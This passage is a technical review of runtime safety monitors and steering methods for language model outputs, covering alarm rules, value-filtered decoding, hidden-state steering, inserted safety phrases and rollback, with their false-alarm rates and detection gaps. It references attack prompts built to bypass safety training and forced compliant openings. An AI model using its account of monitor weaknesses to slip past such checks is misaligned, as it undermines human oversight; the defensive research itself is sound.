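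The short delays leave out the many hallucinations that were missed. The flexible score without accumulation caught 40 percent of the hallucinations, while the recurrent network with a cumulative sum caught 24 percent. When Itkin counted each missed hallucination as if the alarm had come at the end of the answer, average delays rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

The permitted false alarm rate, one per 100 tokens, was also far higher than most operators would accept. The answers averaged about 120 tokens, so if errors were independent, that rate would interrupt about 70 percent of the faithful answers. To interrupt only 5 percent of them, the rate would have to fall to about one false alarm per 2,300 tokens.

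### How e-valuator uses the history

Sadhuka and colleagues introduced e-valuator in December 2025 to stop AI agents and reasoning models that are heading for a wrong answer. A second model, the verifier, scores each tool call or reasoning step. E-valuator then estimates how much more common the scores so far are in failed runs than in successful ones:

*M*ₜ = P(scores up to step *t* | failure) / P(scores up to step *t* | success).

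Suppose each score is either high or low. A low first score occurs in 30 percent of failed runs and 10 percent of successful ones, so the likelihood ratio of failure to success is 3. Among runs that start with a low score, the second score is also low in 60 percent of failures and 20 percent of successes, which multiplies the ratio by 3 again, to 9. If a high third score is then twice as common among the successes, the ratio falls to 4.5.

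Real scores can take many values, so most histories are too rare to count. E-valuator instead trains a separate classifier for each step to predict success from the scores so far. If the classifier's estimate is *g* and a share *P* of all runs succeed, Bayes' rule gives

*M*ₜ = (1 − *g*)/*g* × *P*/(1 − *P*).

If 80 percent of runs succeed in the example, *g* is 0.31 after two low scores. The odds of failure are then 2.25, and multiplying by 4 gives 9, as before.

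The ratio is therefore the current odds of failure divided by the starting odds, which is the gambler's money in the argument from Ville's inequality. If the verifier's scores were true values, earlier scores would not help the classifier, and a limit on the ratio would be equivalent to a threshold on the latest score. With *P* at 0.8, a limit of 10 would correspond to a threshold of about 0.29. E-valuator can improve on a plain threshold only by correcting the scores or by using information in their history that the latest score leaves out.

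One way to set the limit is to use Ville's inequality, which shows that a limit of 1/α keeps the false alarm rate within α if the ratios are exact. In the example, a 20 percent target gives a limit of 5, which the ratio exceeds after the second low score, while a 10 percent target gives a limit of 10 and no alarm. Another way is to record the highest ratio in each held-out successful run and use these values to choose a limit that meets the target with high confidence, even if the ratios are wrong. This requires splitting the labeled data, and Sadhuka and colleagues used half to train the classifiers and half to set the limit.

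They tested the calibrated version on six datasets against a plain threshold calibrated in the same way. On the HotpotQA questions, with a false-alarm target of 40 percent, e-valuator caught 78 percent of the failed runs and stopped 31 percent of the successful ones. The plain threshold caught only 36 percent of the failed runs and stopped 12 percent of the successful ones, far below the 40 percent allowed, possibly because the verifier wrote its probabilities as text. If these were often round numbers, many runs would share the same lowest score, and adjusting the threshold could change the share of runs stopped only in large jumps.

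The unused allowance accounts for less than half of e-valuator's lead. In the same test, the uncalibrated threshold mentioned earlier, which stopped 60 percent of the successful runs, caught 84 percent of the failures. An operator who randomly assigned runs to the two plain thresholds could match e-valuator's false alarm rate of 31 percent and catch about 55 percent of the failures, 23 points fewer than e-valuator caught.

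E-valuator also stopped failed runs sooner on most datasets. On the mathematics dataset MATH, with a 30 percent target, it stopped them after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. Stopping early let it keep 86 percent of the model's original accuracy while using 84 percent of the tokens. The plain threshold needed more than 98 percent of the tokens for similar accuracy.

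### A second comparison favors the simple threshold

Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions of e-valuator with two plain thresholds, one using the average guarantee of conformal risk control and the other a stricter guarantee. They gave every monitor the same scores and calibration data, and ran tests on reasoning steps, dialogue turns and single tokens.

The experiments on reasoning steps used MATH solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, scored by a model trained to judge mathematical steps. The experiments on dialogue turns used Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and Llama Guard scored the turns. The experiments on tokens used FineHarm, scored by a Streaming Content Monitor with 1.5 billion weights, but replaced the monitor's counting rule with the other alarm rules.

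| Test | Unit scored | Which rules caught more | Which raised alarms earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Reasoning step | Calibrated e-valuator and the stricter threshold about equal | Plain thresholds |
| Red-teaming conversations | Dialogue turn | Calibrated e-valuator | Plain thresholds |
| FineHarm | Token | Plain thresholds | Plain thresholds |

False alarms stayed within the target except for e-valuator with the 1/α limit, which exceeded targets of 5 and 10 percent on Mistral's solutions. It also caught the most wrong solutions at low targets, but part of that advantage came from the extra false alarms.

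On MATH, the plain thresholds raised the alarm about halfway through the wrong solutions they caught, while e-valuator raised it much later. Schirmer and colleagues define detection delay as the share of steps completed before a correct alarm, regardless of when the error occurred. If a solution first goes wrong 60 percent of the way through and the monitor reacts at once, the delay is 60 percent by this definition, but Itkin would count it as zero.

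The average delay also leaves out missed cases, which can make a better monitor look slower. Suppose one monitor catches 50 of 100 wrong solutions, each 40 percent of the way through. A second monitor catches the same 50 at the same point and another 30 at 90 percent. The second monitor's average delay is 59 percent, compared with 40 for the first, although it is no slower on any solution. If a miss counts as 100 percent, the second monitor has the lower average, 67 percent against 70. Leaving out misses may explain part of e-valuator's longer delay, particularly in settings where it caught more, but it cannot explain the results on FineHarm, where the plain thresholds both caught more and acted sooner.

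Differences in the scores may also help explain why the two studies disagree. The verifiers in Sadhuka and colleagues' tests were weak, with ROC-AUC between 0.59 and 0.70, leaving more room for the history to add information. On FineHarm, the score came from a model trained for that exact task, and a single threshold already caught nearly all of the harmful answers. Even on MATH, the two studies' results are not directly comparable because they used different verifiers and writing models.

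E-valuator needs a classifier for each step, which is practical for a run with ten tool calls, but an answer of 300 tokens would need 300 classifiers. The last one would take 300 scores as input and could learn only from answers at least 300 tokens long. A plain threshold needs no such training, but as Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge, it treats a score of 0.4 the same at the beginning and the end of an answer, even if low scores are normal at the beginning.

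### Better scores matter more than better rules

Schirmer and colleagues found a detection rate of more than 90 percent with the trained judge, compared with about half with the writing model's own token probabilities. This gap appeared under all four alarm rules, and neither version of e-valuator made up for the weaker score. They also tried measures based on the model's full distribution over next tokens, which did about as well as the single-token probabilities.

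A model's own probabilities measure how expected a token is, not whether it is correct or safe. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) shows this with artificial sequences of token scores. A monitor that accumulated the model's log-probabilities, adjusted for its overall uncertainty, raised the alarm on 42 percent of sequences imitating a model confidently repeating itself and on 63 percent of healthy sequences. The researchers built the sequences to isolate this weakness, so the rates do not predict performance on real text. A model can be just as confident when it writes dangerous instructions, and adding up its confidence over many tokens would not reveal the danger.

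### Learning a signal that suits the rule

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, train the signal and the accumulation rule to work together. Their monitor for AI agents learns readable conditions from past runs, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool call failed." The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. At each step, it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if any learned condition holds and by a number below 1 otherwise. It intervenes when the score reaches 1/α.

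Chen and colleagues tested the method on a coding agent built on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, using 180 programming tasks for learning and 120 for evaluation. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate of 13.6 percent. With only 22 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 35 percent. Stopping these runs saved 34 percent of the tokens. They did not compare the monitor with e-valuator or a plain threshold in this test.

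With α set to 0.01, the evidence had to grow a hundredfold to raise the alarm. This setting alone does not limit false alarms to 1 percent, because the method also allows for some successful runs in which the conditions hold unusually often. With the published settings, each step that meets a condition multiplies the evidence by about 1.066, and each step that meets none multiplies it by 0.77. The alarm therefore needs at least 73 steps, even if all of them meet a condition, and one step that meets none cancels about four that do. A wait this long can suit a coding agent that runs for hundreds of steps, but in a 300-token answer the user could read about a quarter of the text before the alarm.

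## What the system does once the score falls too low

After an alarm, the system has to replace the text it rejected. The mildest fallback is to sample again from the same model, as in value-filtered decoding. When a proposed token scores below *c*, the system draws more candidates and keeps the first one that passes. Einbinder and colleagues allowed *K* = 40 candidates per position. If all 40 fail, the system uses the highest-scoring one.

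The extra computation is small as long as most tokens pass. The predictor needs the hidden state after the proposed token, but the language model computes that state anyway to generate the next token, so only the work on rejected candidates is wasted. The system therefore draws one token first and draws the other 39 only if that token fails.

### The smallest change that removes low-value tokens

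Suppose the model is choosing among five tokens and *c* is 0.5. The last column of the table shows a rival method, exponential reweighting.

| Token | Base probability | Value | Filtered at 0.5 | Reweighted at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.714 | 0.655 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.079 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.214 | 0.161 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.032 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
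| Average value | 0.698 | | 0.882 | 0.818 |

The filter removes B and D, which had a combined probability of 0.3, and divides the other probabilities by 0.7 so that they add up to 1. A is still ten times as likely as E.

A standard measure of how far a new distribution *q* lies from the base distribution π is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*)/π(*y*)), which is zero only if the two are identical. Let *Z* be the total base probability of the acceptable tokens, here 0.7, and let π_*c* be the filtered distribution. Every *q* that gives no probability to low-value tokens satisfies

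KL(*q*, π) = KL(*q*, π_*c*) + log(1/*Z*).

The second term is the same for all of them, and the first is zero only if *q* is the filtered distribution. Filtering is therefore the smallest change that removes the low-value tokens. In the example, its divergence is log(1/0.7), or 0.36.

This holds for one token at a time. Over whole answers, the smallest change would be to sample only from the base model's answers whose score never falls below *c*. That would also make a token less likely if the score often falls below *c* later in the answer, which the filter does not account for.

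### Why exact filtering cannot lower safety

The average value of the next token is 0.698 without the filter and 0.882 with it. Removing every value below *c* cannot lower the average, and the same is true at each later token. After the last token the value equals the label, so the filtered model's share of safe answers is at least as high as the base model's. Einbinder and colleagues prove this by working backward from the end of the answer.

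From any prefix the filter has allowed, the probability of a safe answer is provably at least the threshold *c*. A threshold of 0.5 therefore guarantees only a 50% chance of a safe answer. This guarantee is most informative if the filter stops working partway through, because it then applies to the base model finishing the answer alone. If the filter keeps working and its values are exact, every answer completed without the last resort is safe, because a finished unsafe answer has a value of 0 and its last token cannot pass any threshold above 0.

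If the values were exact, there would also always be an acceptable token after any accepted one. Each value would be the average of the possible next values, so those could not all be below *c* unless the current value was too. Acceptable tokens might still be too rare to turn up in 40 draws. If their total probability is 1 percent, all 40 candidates fail 67 percent of the time.

None of these guarantees hold when the values are estimated, and there may be no token above the threshold. This was uncommon at moderate settings. With a 5 percent target for false interventions, the system had to take a below-threshold token in at most 1 percent of answers in each of the three prompt collections. With a 45 percent target, it did so in about 5 percent of answers. With an extreme target of 85 percent, it did so in 68 percent of answers on HH-RLHF, and raising the limit from 40 to 80 candidates did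 not reduce that share.

### What a redrawn answer looks like

When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base and filtered models both began by disapproving of crime and then offered to "provide some". The base model continued with "advice" for people fascinated by heists, which the judge labeled unsafe, while the filtered model continued with "tips" for people interested in jewelry appraisal.

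Neither word is dangerous, so the choice of word may not explain the whole improvement. After any swap, the model randomly samples the rest of the answer again. If the value is 0.7 before and after the swap, an answer that was going to end badly now has a 70 percent chance of ending well, and one that was going to end well now has a 30 percent chance of ending badly.

After a false alarm, the user sees a fluent answer with no sign that the system intervened. It may differ from the model's original answer by a few words, or everything after the first change may be different. The user has no reason to ask again, even if the original answer would have been better.

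### Reweighting every token

Controlled decoding raises the probability of high-value tokens without forbidding the others. It multiplies each base probability by e^(λ*V*), where λ is the strength, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At strength 2, it raises the average value in the example from 0.698 to 0.818, but B and D still have a combined probability of 11 percent.

Reweighting also changes probabilities when every choice is safe. Suppose the five tokens had values of 0.99, 0.90, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.97. The filter would change nothing, but reweighting at strength 2 would raise A from 50 to 53.8 percent and lower B from 20 to 18.0 percent. In total it would move about 4 percent of the probability. A shift of that size at each of 300 tokens would almost certainly change the answer somewhere. Einbinder and colleagues report that the methods they compared with the filter changed every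 answer.

Reweighting also makes the smallest change to the base model's distribution that meets a requirement, but here the requirement is that the average value reach a chosen target. In the exact form, the strength varies from token to token and is zero whenever the base model already meets the target. With a target of 0.5, it would leave the example unchanged because the average is already 0.698, so the model would still pick B or D 30 percent of the time. The version in the experiments uses a constant strength instead, so it always intervenes.

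ARGS adds a multiple of each likely token's value to its probability and picks the token with the highest total. With a multiplier of 1, the totals for A to E are 1.40, 0.50, 0.95, 0.30 and 1.00, so it always writes A. With a multiplier above 9, it always writes E, which the base model would choose 5 percent of the time. Even with a multiplier near zero, ARGS changes the answers because it always picks the most likely token instead of sampling.

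CARDS, as Einbinder and colleagues implemented it, is closer to a soft filter. It always accepts a token whose value *V* reaches a threshold τ, and accepts a lower-valued token with probability e^((*V* − τ)/0.1). With τ at 0.5, it accepts B 14 percent of the time and D 5 percent, so their combined probability after the redraws is 4.4 percent. The threshold rises during the answer, starting 70 percent of the way from the prompt's value to a chosen target.

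### Errors in the value

An error can change what the filter does only if it moves a token across the threshold. In the five-token example, the value closest to 0.5 is B's 0.3, so as long as every error is smaller than 0.2, the filter removes exactly the same tokens. Reweighting responds to errors of any size. If no error exceeds η, the largest share of probability that errors can move is

tanh(λη/2).

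With errors of up to 0.1, the limit is 10.0 percent at strength 2 and 46 percent at strength 10. The worst case for the five tokens at strength 2 is 9.5 percent, close to the limit.

The filter loses this advantage when likely tokens have values close to the threshold. If two equally likely tokens have values of 0.52 and 0.48, errors of 0.03 can reverse their order, and the filter then always writes the token with the lower value. With reweighting at strength 2, the same errors shift at most 3 percent of the probability. Likely tokens probably often have such close values when the filter is active, because most tokens barely affect how an answer will end. When the current value is near *c*, most of the next values are too.

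A reversal like this changes the text more than its safety, because the true value of the accepted token is 0.48 instead of 0.52. More generally, if no error exceeds η, every token that passes the filter has a true value of at least *c* − η. Reweighting does not guarantee a minimum true value for individual tokens.

An error shared by all tokens can change what the filter removes, but it doesn't affect reweighting. If every estimate is 0.35 too low, the filter would wrongly remove C, whose estimate would fall to 0.45. Reweighting would give the same result as before because the common factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Calibrating the threshold corrects a constant shift, but not one that varies between topics or parts of an answer.

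Einbinder and colleagues also compare the average true value of the chosen tokens. They assume the least favorable errors, which lower the scores of tokens above the threshold by η and raise those of tokens below it by η. Let *M* be the probability that the filter chooses a token whose true value is below *c*, and *P* the probability that reweighting chooses one whose true value is above *c*. When the base model's average is below *c*, the filter's average is higher by at least

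2η(1 − *M* − *P*),

so the filter is ahead whenever *M* + *P* is less than 1. In a simulation with 50 tokens whose values clustered around 0.4, a threshold of 0.55 and errors of 0.1 brought the sum to 1.02. The guarantee no longer applied, although the filter was still ahead by 0.04.

This comparison favors the filter, which requires every token to reach *c*, while reweighting requires only the average to reach *c*. With evenly spread values and a threshold of 0.65, an error-free filter averages about 0.83, and reweighting averages 0.65 by design. Errors of 0.2 narrowed the gap from about 0.18 to 0.11. Most of the filter's advantage therefore comes from its stricter requirement rather than from better resistance to errors.

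### Changing the hidden state

BRT-Align, which Karnik and Bansal introduced in September 2025, changes the model's hidden state. BRT stands for backward reachable tube, the control-theory term for all the states from which a system will end up failing.

The predictor's training target is the worst-case value described earlier, the lowest margin from the current token to the end. The margin is 0.5 minus the probability, according to the classifier trained on tweets, that the text so far is offensive. For margins of 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the targets are −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.1, so the first three tokens count as leading to failure even though the finished text passes. The researchers approximate these targets with the recursion

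*V*ₜ = (1 − γ)ℓₜ + γ min(ℓₜ, *V*ₜ₊₁),

where ℓₜ is the current margin and γ is 0.99. A simpler version of BRT-Align copies the final margin to every token, which gives 0.1 throughout in this example.

When the estimate falls to a set threshold, the system tries random changes to the hidden state at the model's 20th layer. Among changes up to a maximum length, it keeps the one with the highest estimated value. This change may be larger than necessary, although Karnik and Bansal call it minimal. The limit can be large. For Qwen2-1.5B it was 100, while the longest hidden state at that layer had a length of 80. A change of that size could produce a state unlike any in the training data, and the predictor's estimates may be unreliable for such a state.

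Karnik and Bansal report that the worst-case version warns of harmful completions 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. Their detailed results instead give the position of the first flagged token, which averaged from about the 7th to the 12th token, depending on which of the five models was tested. This position alone does not determine how far in advance the warning came, because that also depends on when the offensive text would have appeared. The simpler version raised its first flag later, between the 10th and 29th tokens.

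The table shows results for the worst-case version, averaged over three collections of prompts. Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the answer. RE-Control is an earlier method that also changes hidden states.

| Model | Failed prompts made safe | Coherence on them, RE-Control | Coherence on them, BRT-Align | Safe answers on all prompts, before and after |
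|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 0.56 | 0.47 | 92.0%, 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 73% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 90.1%, 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 0.56 | 0.42 | 92.5%, 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 96.1%, 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 98.1%, 98.3% |

BRT-Align was faster than RE-Control and made more of the failed prompts safe, compared with 17 to 48 percent for RE-Control. Some loss of coherence is expected because a polite answer to an offensive prompt will resemble the prompt less, but some of the steered text is nonsense. For example, Llama2-7b generated a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Ministral's text lost the most coherence, and its results varied widely between training runs.

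Steering helped less across all prompts than its results on failed prompts would imply. If it had fixed 85 percent of Qwen2's unsafe answers and left the safe ones safe, about 1 percent of all answers would still be unsafe, but the measured share was 3.2 percent. The other four models show similar gaps. Steering may have made some safe answers offensive. Averaging over different collections could also explain part of the gap, and the results for all prompts come from a single training run.

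False alarms were frequent. On Llama2-7b, the worst-case version flagged 98 percent of unsafe completions and 25 percent of safe ones. If 90 percent of the model's answers are safe, about 70 percent of the flagged answers would have been safe. When the system steers a safe answer by mistake, it doesn't notify the user, who may get a normal answer or an off-topic one.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control method that keeps generation a set distance from the unsafe boundary, but tests it only in simulations on a small transformer.

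### Inserting a safety phrase

Drawing again from the same model fails when the model almost never writes a safe continuation. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in models that read images and reason in writing before they answer. The prompts were designed to get around the models' safety training. At an unsafe reasoning step, the safest of up to 20 alternatives still scored below the safety threshold. With the phrase "Wait, think safely" inserted, two draws were enough to meet it.

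SafeThink scores each reasoning step with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. If a step scores below the threshold, the system rejects it, inserts a short corrective phrase and generates three new candidate steps. GPT-4 proposed several phrases after reading examples of unsafe reasoning, and the researchers chose the one that most reliably led to safe steps without changing the model's usual probabilities much. The phrase "Wait, think again", which does not mention safety, left the scores below the threshold.

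The table gives averages for several defenses. The attack success rate is the share of attacks for which at least one of three responses contains harmful content, in either the reasoning or the answer. MathVista is a set of mathematics problems with images.

| Defense | Attack success | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| No reasoning | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Shortened reasoning | 31.8% | 53.0% |
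| Safety phrase at the start, always | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

On the five models with published timings, SafeThink added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to responses that took roughly 7 to 9 seconds. Allowing the phrase only in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough. The researchers suggest that these steps set the plan for the rest. They chose the phrase using 500 examples from the four attack collections they also used for evaluation, so it may work less well on other kinds of attack.

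If a service displays the reasoning, a user who triggers a false alarm may see "Wait, think safely" in the middle of it. Otherwise, the user sees only the answer, which may be more cautious than necessary. The unchanged MathVista score is reassuring for mathematics, but math problems rarely resemble harmful requests. The score is weak evidence about harmless questions on drugs, weapons or crime, where false alarms are more likely.

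SafeNudge applies the same idea to ordinary answers but hides the inserted phrase from the user. In *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025) trained a small network to recognize unsafe text from the model's hidden state. When the network detects unsafe text, the system inserts a sentence in which the model apologizes for the unsafe response it was about to give and promises to correct it. The system then repeats the last few visible tokens after this sentence so that the new text joins smoothly to the old.

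The SafeNudge experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 260 harmful requests, and forced each answer to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". They compared SafeNudge with a filter that gives zero probability to any token the network flags. This filter is much like value-filtered decoding but uses a different score.

| | No safeguard | Token filter | SafeNudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 55.4% | 45.4% | 25.0% |
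| Score on ordinary tasks | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Seconds per token on harmful requests | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The filter probably did worse partly because the forced opening makes safe continuations unlikely, and a filter can only choose among the model's candidate continuations. SafeNudge was much less effective on a version of the model without safety training, where it reduced unsafe answers from 82.7 to 72.3 percent. This suggests that SafeNudge's phrase works mainly by triggering cautious behavior the model has already learned.

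Only 1.5 percent of the unprotected model's answers to ordinary tasks were unsafe, so nearly all interventions on those tasks must have been false alarms. With 260 tasks, part of the drop from 0.61 to 0.55 could be due to chance. After a false alarm, the user sees an answer that changes direction for no apparent reason and may no longer follow the instructions.

### Rolling back and revising

A system can also delete text it has already written, as long as the user has not seen it. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the latest 40 tokens in a hidden buffer while a separate safety classifier checks the answer every 20 tokens. If a check fails, the system deletes the buffer and returns the model to its earlier state. It then asks the model to criticize what it wrote, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The criticism fills the buffer, and the answer continues from there.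 The system makes at most five attempts.

Without a safeguard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to BeaverTails prompts 12.3 percent of the time. Deleting the buffer and drawing new text reduced the rate only to 10.1 percent, although each attempt replaced 40 tokens. Adding self-criticism reduced it to 4.5 percent. Quality, measured as the share of comparisons won against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 58.3 percent with plain redrawing to 56.0 percent with self-criticism. The instruction to reflect and the apologetic opening each helped on their own, but they worked best together.

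The same study shows the benefit of intervening only after an alarm. Contrastive decoding lowers the probability of tokens favored by a second model that has been prompted to behave badly. Applied at full strength to every token, it reduced harmful answers to 6.6 percent, but quality fell almost to zero. When the system used it only to rewrite rejected buffers, harmful answers fell to 4.6 percent and quality stayed at 49.6 percent. With ARGS, here guided by the safety classifier, harmful answers also fell, from 11.6 to 6.6 percent, and quality rose from 53.1 to 56.2 percent.

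A larger buffer lets the system return to a point before the answer went wrong. With a single retry, increasing the buffer to 60 tokens reduced harmful answers to about 1 percent but also lowered quality. A larger buffer also makes every user wait longer for the first word, including the great majority whose answers never set off an alarm.

The system releases the apology to the user as part of the answer, although Hu and colleagues describe the correction as invisible. After a false alarm, a harmless explanation breaks off and the model apologizes even though it did nothing wrong. The instruction that prompts the apology also refers to "a user's harmful request", so a false alarm gives the model wrong information about the user, which could make the rest of the answer unhelpful.

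### Stopping or refusing

The simplest fallback is to end the answer, with or without a message that explains why. Karnik and Bansal mention this option for BRT-Align but did not measure it. Its effect depends largely on the monitor's two error rates. The better monitor in the earlier calibration example caught 112 of 140 unsafe answers and flagged 5 percent of the 860 safe ones. Stopping would end those 112 unsafe answers and 43 safe ones, while 28 unsafe answers would get through. If the system instead steered flagged answers and succeeded 73 percent of the time, as BRT-Align did on Llama2-7b, about 30 of the 112 would stay unsafe, bringing the total number of unsafe answers to 58.

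Fonseca and colleagues measured how many answers their network would reject at different thresholds. A higher score means more danger. At thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8, the network would have rejected a large share of the answers to harmful requests but few answers to ordinary tasks. It usually flagged answers to harmful requests within the first 5 to 20 tokens, so a system that stopped there would have shown the user very little.

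A late stop can leave a dangerous fragment on the screen, such as "Mix bleach with vinegar and". If the answer was about to become a warning, stopping there would be worse than letting it continue. An operator can avoid this by deleting the visible text or by holding back the last few words from display, as CARE does.

Stopping by mistake is a form of over-refusal that denies the user the rest of a safe answer. It is also the easiest error to notice, because the user sees the answer break off. The user can then rephrase the question or complain, which gives the operator evidence of false alarms that silent rewriting would hide. To stop fewer answers, the operator can have the system redraw or revise the text first, check the result, and stop only if the new text also fails.

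## How much safety is gained at each rate of intervention

Value-filtered decoding redraws any token that scores below the threshold, so it helps only if the redrawn answers are safer than the originals. Einbinder and colleagues measured this at target false-intervention rates of 5, 25, 45, 65 and 85 percent. We can also calculate from their figures how many answers the filter changes for each additional safe one.

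### Models, prompts and measures

The base models were three small open ones: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's gemma-4-E4B. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. The baselines for the filter were ordinary sampling without intervention, controlled decoding, ARGS and CARDS. All the steering methods used the same predictor, so differences between them come from how they use its scores.

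The paper's sample answers and decoding-speed charts are for Mistral-7B. Its tables of harmlessness, helpfulness and unchanged answers do not name a base model. They are probably for Mistral-7B too, but they could be for one of the other models.

Harmlessness is the share of answers that the judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labels safe. The same model also judged helpfulness, and was told to count compliance as helpful even when the request is criminal. If a user asks how to carjack someone and the answer explains how to avoid a carjacking, the judge must label it unhelpful. Refusals on moral grounds and safe alternatives count as unhelpful too. When the filter turns harmful instructions into a refusal, harmlessness therefore rises and helpfulness falls, so the operator wants some of the loss in helpfulness.

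A separate reward model scored overall quality. To measure similarity, the researchers used a small language model to convert the steered answer and the base model's answer into lists of numbers representing their meaning. They compared the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the answers are identical.

### Results at the five target rates

The table shows results with up to 40 candidates per token. The first row is the base model without a filter, and the paper's tables don't include a helpfulness figure for it.

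| Target rate | HH-RLHF: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | – | 100% | 86% | – | 100% |
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
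| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

At high targets, the filter clearly reduced the share of unsafe continuations, from 16 to 4 percent on HH-RLHF and from 14 to 5 percent on BeaverTails. At the 5 percent target, it made no measurable difference on either dataset.

The samples are small. The standard errors of the harmlessness and helpfulness figures imply about 200 prompts (for example, 3.5 points on a share of 50 percent), while the unchanged shares come from about 500. With 200 prompts, harmlessness has to change by roughly 6 points to be distinguishable from chance. The HH-RLHF gains are that large at targets of 45 percent and above, but the BeaverTails gains are only that large from 65 percent.

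Einbinder and colleagues also ran each setting with 10, 20 and 80 candidates, which gives a partial check. Averaged over all four candidate counts, harmlessness at the 25 percent target was 90.6 percent on HH-RLHF and 86.4 percent on BeaverTails. The HH-RLHF gain at this target is therefore probably real, but BeaverTails answers seem to need a stricter filter before they improve at all.

Averaged in the same way, helpfulness fell from 49 to 43 percent on HH-RLHF between the lowest and highest targets, and from 57 to 52 percent on BeaverTails. Harmlessness rose by more than helpfulness fell on both datasets. These figures do not separate lost compliance with harmful requests from lost ordinary usefulness.

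The best results are uncertain because they depend on an imperfect judge. Its labels disagreed with the researchers' own on 8.6 percent of a balanced sample, about twice the 4 percent of answers it called unsafe at the 65 percent target. The filter also keeps resampling until the text satisfies a predictor trained to imitate this judge, so some of the measured gain may come from unsafe answers that the judge fails to detect.

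### Changes per additional safe answer

Dividing the share of answers changed by the gain in harmlessness gives the number of answers changed per additional safe answer. The gain is net because the filter also makes some safe answers unsafe.

| Target rate | HH-RLHF: changed per 100 | Extra safe answers | Changes for each | BeaverTails: changed per 100 | Extra safe answers | Changes for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
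| 5% | 16.8 | −1.0 | No gain | 14.8 | 0.5 | Too small to tell |
| 25% | 36.4 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 30.8 | −0.5 | No gain |
| 45% | 55.8 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 51.8 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| 65% | 68.6 | 12.0 | 5.7 | 69.0 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| 85% | 87.2 | 12.0 | 7.3 | 85.0 | 9.0 | 9.4 |

On HH-RLHF, the filter changes about six answers for each additional safe answer, and on BeaverTails it changes nine or more. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the paper tabulates harmlessness only at the 85 percent target. At that target, the filter changed 88 percent of the answers and harmlessness rose from 76 to 93.5 percent, which is about five changes for each additional safe answer. The filter has more to fix on PKU-SafeRLHF because 24 percent of the base model's answers are unsafe.

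The filter mostly changes answers that were already safe. At the 65 percent target on HH-RLHF, it may disturb up to 55 of the 84 safe answers in every 100. Even if it repaired all 16 unsafe answers, it would make more than four changes per repair at that limit.

The safety gained per changed answer falls as the target intervention rate rises, which the averages don't show. On HH-RLHF, raising the target from 5 to 25 percent changes another 20 answers per 100 and makes 6.5 more safe, or about one for every three changed. From 25 to 45 percent, and again from 45 to 65, the gain is about one for every five changed. Raising the target from 65 to 85 percent changes another 19 answers per 100 with no measured gain in safety, and Einbinder and colleagues advise against a target that high.

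### Why the 5 percent target brought no gain

The 5 percent row is puzzling because the filter did intervene, changing 16.8 of every 100 HH-RLHF answers. Under the target, it could disturb at most 5 percent of the 84 safe answers, or 4.2 answers. The other 12.6 must have been unsafe, so the filter intervened in about 79 percent of the 16 unsafe answers. This is consistent with the predictor's accuracy tests on HH-RLHF, where it caught 69 to 78 percent of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged about 3 to 5 percent of safe ones.

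With the filter on, 17 answers in 100 were unsafe, compared with 16 without it. At most 3.4 of those 17 were answers the filter left unchanged, so at least 13.6 were among the 16.8 it changed. About 80 percent of the changed answers were therefore unsafe, and about 75 percent would have been unsafe without the filter.

The pattern was the same on BeaverTails. The filter changed 14.8 of every 100 answers, which must have included at least 10.5 of the 14 unsafe ones. Harmlessness was 86.5 percent with the filter and 86 percent without it.

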